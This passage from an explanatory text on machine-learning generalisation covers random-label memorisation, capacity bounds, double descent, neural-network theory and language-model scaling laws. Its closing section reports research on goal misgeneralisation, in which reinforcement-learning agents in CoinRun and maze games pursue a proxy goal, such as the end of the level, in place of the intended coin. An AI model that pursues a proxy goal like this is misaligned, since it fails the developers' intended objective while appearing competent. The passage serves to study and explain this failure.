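Regularisation explains only part of the success on new images. On ImageNet, Inception's test accuracy was 77.84 per cent with three common forms of regularisation and 59.80 per cent with none, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. With two of the three forms, the network still memorised 91 per cent of the random labels. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when the training objective penalised large weights.

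Inception's 14.25 per cent test error on CIFAR-10 is probably almost all estimation error. A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels could presumably also learn the correct labels of the 10,000 test images, so its approximation error on those images should be close to zero.

When the labels of new images are random too, the excess risk depends on the loss function. Every classifier is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the memorising network has no excess zero-one risk. Under logarithmic loss, it can do much worse than the Bayes optimum, which gives each class a probability of 10 per cent and has a loss of about 2.3. A network that puts 99 per cent on one class and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 6.1.

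### Capacity and the uniform-convergence bound

Learning theorists traditionally explained success on new cases by the limited capacity of the model class. For tasks with two labels, a standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, because lines can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. With high probability, every function in the class satisfies

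population risk ≤ empirical risk + C × √(d/n),

where n is the number of examples and C is a constant. Theorists call this uniform convergence because the same bound holds for all functions in the class at once, including whichever one training returns.

Suppose that C = 1 and the developer has 50,000 examples. A class with d = 125 then has a gap of at most 0.05, so a model with no training errors is wrong on at most 5 per cent of new cases. The bound on the gap rises to 0.32 for d = 5,000 and to 1 for d = 50,000. Once it reaches 1, it is uninformative, because no error rate exceeds 1. If we take the parameter count of the small Inception network as its capacity, the bound is 5.7, and reducing it to 0.05 would require 660 million images.

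A better estimate of the capacity would not help much, because networks of this size really can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n different examples with k input values each. The construction has three steps:

1. Use k weights to add up the input values so that each example gets its own position on a line.
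2. Give the network n ReLU neurons, one for each example, with each neuron's threshold just below the position of its example. A neuron then outputs zero for all earlier examples.
3. Choose the output weights in order. Each one corrects the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

If three examples are at positions 1, 2 and 3 and their desired outputs are 0, 1 and 0, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give output weights of 0, 2 and −6. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

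The random-label experiment also comes close to measuring another form of capacity, the Rademacher complexity. To estimate it, we assign +1 or −1 to each training example at random, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over many random assignments. A class that can fit every assignment has a complexity of 1, the maximum for functions with outputs between −1 and +1. Zhang and colleagues expect a value of about 1 for their networks, which again gives a trivial bound.

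The bound is correct. It has to cover every function in the class, including some that fit the training data perfectly but fail on everything else. If a developer added the 10,000 test images to the training set with wrong labels, Inception could presumably learn all 60,000 labels. It would then make no errors on the original training set and get every test image wrong. Capacity alone cannot explain why training on the 50,000 true labels leads to a much better network.

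Other theorists look at the training algorithm instead of the class. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced, in the worst case over all datasets. This worst case is the same for true and random labels, so uniform stability cannot explain the difference in test accuracy either.

### The solution that gradient descent picks

The role of the algorithm is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model predicts a weighted sum of an input's features. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings can fit the data. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and the answer 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit it exactly, but for a new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 3 and 5.

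Gradient descent from zero weights ends at (1, 2), as long as its steps are small enough to converge. This is the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The same holds for any number of examples, by the following argument:

1. With squared loss, the gradient for one example is proportional to the prediction error times the example's features. Each step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights.
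2. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs. In the example they are a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits the answer is (1, 2) itself.
3. Any other solution makes the same predictions on the training examples. It therefore differs from this one by a vector u that is perpendicular to every training input, and so also to the weights that gradient descent found. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of the other solution is larger by the squared length of u.

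The squared norms of the three solutions are 5, 10 and 25. The starting point matters, since gradient descent from (4, −2) ends at (5, 0), which fits the training example equally well. Theorists call this kind of preference implicit bias because it comes from the algorithm and its starting point, not from the objective.

Minimum-norm solutions can predict well. Zhang and colleagues computed one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of features. The solution fitted every training label and had a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform reduced the error to 0.6 per cent, and regularisation did not improve either result. On CIFAR-10, a similar method that used random convolutional filters had a test error of 17 per cent, or 15 per cent with regularisation.

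However, a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions. The wavelet transform halved the test error on MNIST but increased the norm from about 220 to 390. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm is only a small part of the explanation. Their derivation also covers only models that are linear in their weights, so it does not apply to neural networks.

### Double descent

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error suggests that test error first falls and then rises as a model class grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and colleagues found that test error can fall a second time once the models are large enough to fit the training data exactly. This pattern is called double descent, and the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is the interpolation threshold. *Understanding the double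 descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) places the threshold for classifiers where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 that is 500,000 parameters, so all the networks in the table are well beyond it.

We can calculate the curve for linear regression. Suppose there are 100 examples with p independent, normally distributed features of variance 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of all p features plus noise, and the sum and the noise each have variance 1. Every class then contains the true function, so the approximation error is zero. If gradient descent starts from zero and runs until it converges, the expected excess risk is

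p / (99 − p) for p below 99, and

100 / (p − 101) + (1 − 100/p) for p above 101.

The fractions p / (99 − p) and 100 / (p − 101) give the error caused by fitting noise. The term 1 − 100/p comes from the part of the true weights that gradient descent cannot learn from 100 examples, because it only finds weights that are combinations of the training inputs.

| Features | Harm from noise | Missed signal | Excess risk |
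|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Near the threshold, only one or very few solutions fit the data, and they need very large weights to reproduce the noise. With many more features, gradient descent can spread the fit to the noise across all of them, so the noise has little effect on a new prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of variance, which is how much predictions differ between training sets. Variance peaks at the threshold and can fall again beyond it if the algorithm finds a solution with a small norm.

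The second descent does not guarantee a useful model. With 10,000 features, the excess risk is 1.00, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always do better.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results for linear regression, kernel methods and random-feature models, but no complete theory. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) notes that simple linear models do not show every feature of double descent. Explaining the peak required separating the variance caused by different sources of randomness in training.

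### When fitting noise does little harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The model in the previous example could not do this because the signal was spread over as many features as the noise. Suppose instead that one strong feature with variance 1 carries the whole signal, and the remaining features are weak. There are again 100 examples, the noise has variance 1, and gradient descent starts from zero and fits every answer exactly. The excess risk is then approximately as follows.

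| Irrelevant features | Variance of each | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 0.0067 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the minimum-norm solution uses the strong feature for the signal, because a weak feature would need a much larger weight to have the same effect. It uses the weak features to reproduce the noise. A new example has a different combination of weak features, so the memorised noise adds only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the risk. Estimating the strong feature's weight from 100 noisy answers adds another 0.01, and would do so even if the model did not fit the noise.

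In the second row, the irrelevant features have the same total variance, but there are too few of them to dilute the noise. The third row has enough irrelevant features, but each is as strong as the relevant one, and together they absorb almost all of the signal. In linear regression, benign overfitting therefore requires the signal to lie in far fewer strong directions than there are examples. The remaining directions must far outnumber the examples and have variances similar to one another, and the total of those variances must be small compared with the number of examples.

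These conditions concern the data as well as the model, so a developer cannot meet them just by adding parameters. Fitting noise was not clearly benign on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, Inception still fitted all of them, but its test error rose steadily to 90 per cent. Some of that increase would have occurred even if the network had not fitted the noise, because it had fewer correct labels to learn from.

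### What theorists can prove about neural networks

For neural networks, one approach is to measure capacity by the size of the weights instead of their number. Jiao and colleagues review bounds based on a quantity K. To compute it, we add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, including its bias term, take the largest sum in each layer (at least 1 for hidden layers), and multiply these over the layers. For ReLU networks with L layers and k inputs between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

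2K × √(L + 2 + log(k + 1)) / √n.

The number of neurons per layer does not appear in the formula, so a network can be arbitrarily wide without weakening the bound, provided K stays fixed.

The bound can still be too large to be useful. With four layers, 2,352 inputs and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.033 × K, which is below 1 only if K is below about 30. A neuron with 512 incoming weights of average size 0.02 has a sum of about 10. If every layer had a largest sum of 10, K would be 10,000 and the bound would be about 330.

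Jiao and colleagues also trained networks of different widths to solve a differential equation. The widest network had 785 times as many parameters as the narrowest, but its K was only 3.8 times as large, and its relative error was 0.10 per cent, compared with 1.34 per cent for the narrowest. This supports the view that the parameter count overstates capacity. It does not confirm the bound, because the bound requires a limit on K set in advance and these networks were trained without one.

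Theorists can turn such bounds into guarantees on the excess risk, but they usually assume that training finds the empirical risk minimiser. One result in the survey applies to any sufficiently wide network with a suitable limit on K. For a target function of ten inputs with about one derivative, halving its bound on the excess risk takes 2¹³ (about 8,000) times as much data.

Jiao and colleagues also present analyses that bound all three errors together for networks trained by a specified algorithm. Each network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of many small ReLU networks. After every step, the algorithm pulls the weights inside the small networks back to within a fixed distance of their random starting values and limits the total size of the output weights. The analysis compares the trained network with a good network that theorists construct by hand, so it does not require finding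 the empirical risk minimiser.

For a smooth target function and noise without extreme outliers, the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of examples, n, grows. However, the number of small networks must grow faster than n to the power c(log n + 1), for some constant c. If c were 1, 1,000 examples would require more than 10²³ small networks. The guaranteed risk also falls slowly. With ten inputs and one derivative, halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times for the best possible method. Jiao and colleagues state that the proofs do not cover ordinary fully connected or convolutional networks trained in the usual way.

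Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can train fully connected ReLU networks of any depth to the best possible generalisation rate for the class of target functions they consider. They proved the same for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step. Their proof relies on the neural tangent kernel. When a network is extremely wide, its weights barely move during training, so it behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights, and theorists can apply results about kernel methods.

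The theorem assumes squared loss, inputs of length 1, bounded answers, a particular random initialisation and a target function that is smooth relative to the kernel. In a basic case, a network with L layers and n training examples needs a width of order L¹⁴ × n^7.5. For three layers and 50,000 examples, that is about 10⁴² neurons per layer, ignoring an unspecified constant, whereas the perceptrons in Zhang's experiment had 512. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can in principle train deep networks as well as any method could, but it does not explain the success of networks of ordinary size. The kernel approximation also leaves out the new features that networks can learn when their weights move further during training.

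### What remains of the classical trade-off

Excess risk still splits into the same three errors, and the uniform-convergence bound is still correct. The bound is useful when the number of training examples is much larger than the model's capacity. But developers can no longer rely on the rule that they should stop enlarging a model before it can fit the training data exactly. Test error can keep falling beyond that point, just as the loss of language models often falls when developers enlarge them.

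The newer theorems still involve a trade-off between approximation and estimation error, but it depends on other quantities. In the bounds based on weight size, a higher limit on K lets the network approximate more functions but increases the statistical error. In the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, training time controls the trade-off. Longer training brings the network closer to the target function but makes it more sensitive to the sample. In the basic case, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a very wide network is t/n + 1/t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. This is smallest at t = √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples. The theorem therefore supports stopping early and gives no guarantee for a network trained until it has memorised every label.

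Stopping training early makes the optimisation error negative when it improves test performance, but this benefit varies between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16 per cent during training and ended at 59.80 per cent. They saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

Developers can estimate the population risk without any of these theorems by testing the network on images kept out of training. The trained network is a single fixed function during the test, so the accuracy of the estimate does not depend on its capacity. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Inception's error rate of 14.25 per cent on CIFAR-10 would be between about 12.9 and 15.6 per cent on new images. This holds only if the new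 images come from the same distribution and the developer has not used the test set to choose the network.

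## Language-model scaling laws

Tests on held-out examples measure a network's population risk only after it has been trained. Developers of large language models want to know the risk beforehand, because they can usually afford only one full-size run and must decide in advance how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. To make these choices, they use scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many smaller models. The best-known one has separate terms for noise, model size and data, so it comes close to measuring the three errors.

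### Learning under a budget

Bottou and Bousquet had already formulated the general problem. The developer chooses the model class, the number of training examples n, and a tolerance ρ, which is how far the empirical risk may remain above its minimum. The aim is to minimise the sum of the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors within limits on the number of examples and computing time.

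If examples run out first, the developer has time to make ρ tiny, and only the trade-off between approximation and estimation error remains. If time runs out first, the algorithm cannot process all the available examples, and fitting the same examples more accurately leaves less time for new ones.

This affects the choice of algorithm. Gradient descent evaluates the gradients of all n examples at every step, whereas stochastic gradient descent evaluates only one. To reach tolerance ρ, gradient descent needs about κ log(1/ρ) steps and stochastic gradient descent needs about νκ²/ρ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the empirical risk and ν measures how much the gradients of single examples vary.

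Suppose there are a million examples and 100 parameters, with κ = 10 and ν = 100. Ignoring constant factors, the two algorithms need the following numbers of gradient evaluations.

| Tolerance ρ | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 million | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 69 million | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 138 million | 10 billion |

With 100 parameters and a million examples, stochastic gradient descent reaches a tolerance of 0.001 seven times faster than gradient descent. Gradient descent is the better optimiser, since each further decimal place of accuracy takes it 23 more passes through the data, while stochastic gradient descent needs ten times as many steps. But the estimation error is around 0.0009 even under favourable assumptions, so a tolerance far below 0.001 barely improves the population risk.

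The running time of stochastic gradient descent also does not depend on n. To cut the combined estimation and optimisation error to a tenth, stochastic gradient descent needs ten times as long. Gradient descent needs between 10 and 100 times as long, ignoring logarithms, because it needs more examples and has to process all of them at every step. Stochastic gradient descent can therefore reach a low combined error sooner, even though it is slower at minimising the training objective. A large κ can still reverse this ranking at moderate accuracy, because the running time of stochastic gradient descent grows with the square of κ.

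These results are upper bounds for models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss. They leave out approximation error because the model class is fixed. They do not apply directly to language models, but developers of language models face the same kind of budget and train with variants of stochastic gradient descent.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The training texts had 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They fitted the formula

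loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can process only half as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing as training the earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

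An appendix to their paper derives the formula from a version of the risk decomposition. It compares the Bayes optimum, the best transformer with N parameters, and the transformer that results from a single pass over D tokens. The loss is then the sum of three parts:

1. The risk of the Bayes optimum, which is noise. This corresponds to E.
2. The extra risk of the best transformer of size N, which is approximation error. This corresponds to A/N^α.
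3. The extra risk of the trained transformer, which is estimation error plus optimisation error. This corresponds to B/D^β.

The sum is exact, but the power laws are an assumption. For simplified cases, theory suggests exponents of about ½ for both terms. The published fit has lower ones: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla it gives

A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.08

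B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.16

loss ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the approximation error by 0.03, while its additional training text lowers the data term by 0.09. If the formula is right, Chinchilla's excess risk is about 0.25 per token, a third of which is approximation error.

### Estimation and optimisation error in the data term

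The measured loss includes the estimation and optimisation errors only as a sum, the data term. To separate them, we would need the empirical risk minimiser for the D tokens, which a single pass does not produce. If that minimiser has memorised the text and predicts new text badly, the estimation error is large and the optimisation error is large and negative.

In a single pass over the data, each additional token both adds information about the language and allows more training. Chinchilla's training was close to a single pass. It covered the main collection of web text 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but the other sources less than once. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) splits D into the number of training steps and the number of tokens per step. This split affects the loss, but the Chinchilla law does not account for it.

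Estimation error can be large even when training loss and test loss are close. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that the difference between the two losses is tiny for language models trained for few passes over their data. When every token is new to the model, training loss is measured on text the model has not yet trained on, just as test loss is, so the two agree on average even if more text would greatly improve the model.

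The shape of the curve does not separate the two errors either. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) analysed gradient descent on a quadratic loss without sampling data, so there was no estimation error. Under suitable conditions, the loss still followed a formula like Chinchilla's, with the number of training steps in place of D. A power law in D could therefore come from optimisation error alone.

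### The 2024 refit

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the losses from the colours of the dots. Its fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table compares the two fits (totals may differ from the sums because of rounding).

| Fit | Model | E | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
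|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The predicted losses change little, but Chinchilla's estimated data term falls by more than half and its estimated excess risk falls from 0.25 to 0.16. So a formula can predict the total loss well even when its estimates of the separate terms are unreliable.

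The refit also resolves a contradiction in the Chinchilla results. The published fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their two other methods supported. At the best split of a compute budget, making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the loss as much as training on 1 per cent fewer tokens raises it, so α times the model-size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published fit gives 0.028 and 0.046 for these products, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the refit, both products are about 0.028, so Chinchilla is close to optimal.

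Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The published β of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also made the confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

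For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The optimum also accounts only for training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Why E is not a proven floor

E is the loss that the fitted curve approaches as N and D grow without limit. Nobody has trained a model at that limit, so the estimate of E assumes that the curve keeps the same form beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82, and including the five unusual runs they left out raises it to 1.89.

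Volkova and colleagues fitted the formula separately for five optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, and got values of E from 1.80 to 2.11. The entropy of text cannot depend on the optimiser, so at least some of these values are wrong as estimates of it. The fits were also unstable, because a change in one constant can compensate for a change in another.

Hoffmann and colleagues define the Bayes optimum for predictions from a limited stretch of preceding text, so even a perfect estimate of it would apply only to that task. A model that could read further back might predict the next token better, so its floor could be lower. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar law in which the constant is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, but the derivation does not guarantee that a fitted constant equals that entropy.

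### Repeated text

When developers run short of text, they train on it several times. The model then processes more tokens than there are unique tokens, and researchers can vary the two numbers separately. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one term for too little training, which shrinks as the model processes more tokens, and another for overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks as the number of unique tokens increases. For a single pass with little overfitting, its formula reduces approximately to the Chinchilla law.

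According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on fresh text, that useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that gains end at 40. Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text, so in it extra passes can become useless but never harmful.

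Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they can be harmful, especially for large models. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

P × (number of extra passes) × N / (number of unique tokens).

The penalty grows with model size, as estimation error does in classical theory, whereas Chinchilla's data term does not depend on N. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also conclude that separate terms for model size and data give the wrong formula for repeated text. Separate terms may be too simple even without repetition. *Skaling* (2026) lets model size and data interact, which reduced the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds on one collection of runs.

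Lovelace and colleagues tested their law by training three models on 500 million unique tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, using a different law to set each model's size and number of passes over the data. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. The resulting perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 20.44. The law of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a perplexity of 19.34. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a perplexity of 17.73, so the loss was 0.14 lower than with the Chinchilla law. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, cut the penalty coefficient by about 70 per cent.

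Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repetitions. That is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text had a higher loss than the single pass.

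The two papers differ on how to use a large computing budget when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues recommend ever larger models with fewer passes over the text. Chai and Xiong predict that model size and passes should grow together until the loss stops improving, after which any further computing within the range they tested increases the loss. Their largest model in that analysis had 361 million parameters, far fewer than the 2.2 billion of the model that did best in the other experiment. They also used one training recipe throughout. The difference may come from the range of model sizes or from the regularisation.

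### Isolating optimisation error

Two runs with the same architecture and the same training text have the same approximation error and the same empirical risk minimiser, so any difference between their population risks is a difference in optimisation error. Researchers can therefore compare optimisation errors even though nobody knows their absolute size.

The order of the text alone can greatly affect the loss. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each section several times in a row, instead of going through the whole text several times, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (the base-2 logarithmic loss divided by the number of bytes of text). For comparison, Chinchilla's loss on one collection of web text is 0.667 bits per byte.

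The choice of optimiser also matters. Volkova and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with four newer ones on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Separate fits for each optimiser were unstable, so they kept AdamW's constants and fitted only two factors for each newer optimiser, one that multiplies N and one that multiplies D. For the optimiser Muon, the factor for D was 2.08 in one family of models and 1.41 in another. In the first family, Muon reduced the data term about as much as doubling the text would have with AdamW.

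The factor for N stayed within about 5 per cent of 1 for every optimiser, as we would expect if the model-size term is approximation error, which does not depend on the algorithm. This result supports the interpretation of the terms better than a good fit alone could.

As with Bottou and Bousquet's algorithms, the time each step takes also matters. The optimiser SOAP had a data factor of 2.57 in the first family, but its steps take longer. When Volkova and colleagues used running time instead of tokens, the factor was 1.44, which depends heavily on hardware and software.

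It is less clear whether such gains persist in much larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits separate laws to AdamW and Muon and predicts that Muon will have the higher loss at 7 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the published constants put the difference at 0.002, which is smaller than the fits' typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so the fits do not establish which optimiser is better at that size. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and the two had nearly identical exponents. If that pattern continues, Muon's relative advantage in compute would stay about the same as training runs grow.

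Developers can also reduce optimisation error by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Large steps make fast progress at first, but random variation in the gradients then keeps the weights moving around a good solution. Developers therefore lower the learning rate during training, often along a cosine curve. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that had completed this curve. They found that planning the curve for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the actual one clearly worsened the final loss, even with the same N and D.

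In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates so far and added a term for the benefit of lowering the rate. After fitting this law to at most three runs, they could predict the loss throughout training for other schedules. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The schedule they found keeps the rate constant for a long time before lowering it, and it beat the cosine schedule on a 400-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens.

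A better learning-rate schedule may also change how fast the error falls as the amount of data, D, increases. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the loss of a simplified regression model into noise, approximation error, signal not yet learned and accumulated gradient noise. They considered a single pass over the data with a large enough model and a well-chosen peak learning rate. For one difficult class of tasks, the excess risk falls as D^(−1/3) if the learning rate stays constant but as D^(−1/2) if it is later lowered. With 100 times the data, the excess risk falls to about a fifth of its value with the constant rate and to a tenth with the lowered rate. They also fitted their formula to language models with up to a billion parameters, but their proof covers only the regression model.

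### Average loss and performance on a task

If E were the true entropy, an excess risk of 0.16 per token would mean, by Pinsker's inequality, that the probability the model gives to any set of possible next tokens is wrong by at most √(0.16/2), or about 0.28, on average. This bound is weak for a model that is supposed to be close to optimal, and it applies only when the model continues real text. When the model writes an answer, it continues its own text, which may contain errors.

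Small differences in average loss can accompany large differences in task performance. The two fits put Chinchilla's loss only 0.03 to 0.06 below Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent correctly, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 types of text that Hoffmann and colleagues compared.

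A model with a lower average loss can still have a higher loss on some kinds of text. The model Jurassic-1 had a higher loss than Chinchilla on most of the text types where both had results, but a lower loss on mathematics problems (1.037 against 1.111 bits per byte). In two of the comparisons by Lovelace and colleagues, the model with the lower perplexity did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks, but the differences were only 0.01 and 0.02 bits per byte and may be due to chance.

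A model can also fail completely at a rare task with almost no effect on its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit of a product, and a model that cannot multiply gives each of the ten digits the same probability. Its loss on those tokens is log 10, or about 2.3, so learning to multiply perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.00023. That is less than a tenth of the typical error of the scaling-law fits for AdamW and Muon. A developer who needs a model to multiply correctly has to test multiplication separately.

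## Game-playing agents trained on the correct score

A game-playing agent can have a nearly perfect average score and still fail consistently in certain situations. Researchers have studied such failures in CoinRun, a simple video game, and in the board game Go. In both games the reward is exactly what the developer wants, a coin or a win, so misspecification cannot explain the failures. (Developers of chatbots often have to learn the reward itself from human ratings, which adds errors of its own.)

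### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program can generate as many different levels as developers want. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall.

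The trained agent reliably reached the coin in levels like these. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin a little more often than this, which need not mean that the coin attracted it. In the later paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent also did 3.63 per cent better than expected, plausibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

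Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels where the coin was placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents miss it far less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

Some tasks need more variety than this. In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. In the test, it still went to that corner, wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

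### Why the training levels could not settle the goal

The policies "reach the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same place in every original training level and earn the same 10 points. Their empirical risks are therefore equal, and adding any number of levels of this kind would not change that. The policy the agent learns depends on the implicit bias of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal if it relies on simpler features than the true goal or provides more frequent feedback.

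The agent has almost no excess risk if the population consists of levels with the coin at the end. Its excess risk is large on levels with randomly placed coins because of distribution shift, as with the vision model that recognised insects only on foliage.

A reward can also leave the right behaviour in new situations undefined. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it. The training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered more, so this choice was a mistake only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was a mistake because its reward for touching the coin applies wherever the coin is.

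### Goal misgeneralisation and inner misalignment

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system, with or without rewards. A system's goal has misgeneralised if three conditions hold in a new setting:

1. The system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
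2. Its behaviour does not fit that goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal, which also fitted its behaviour in training.

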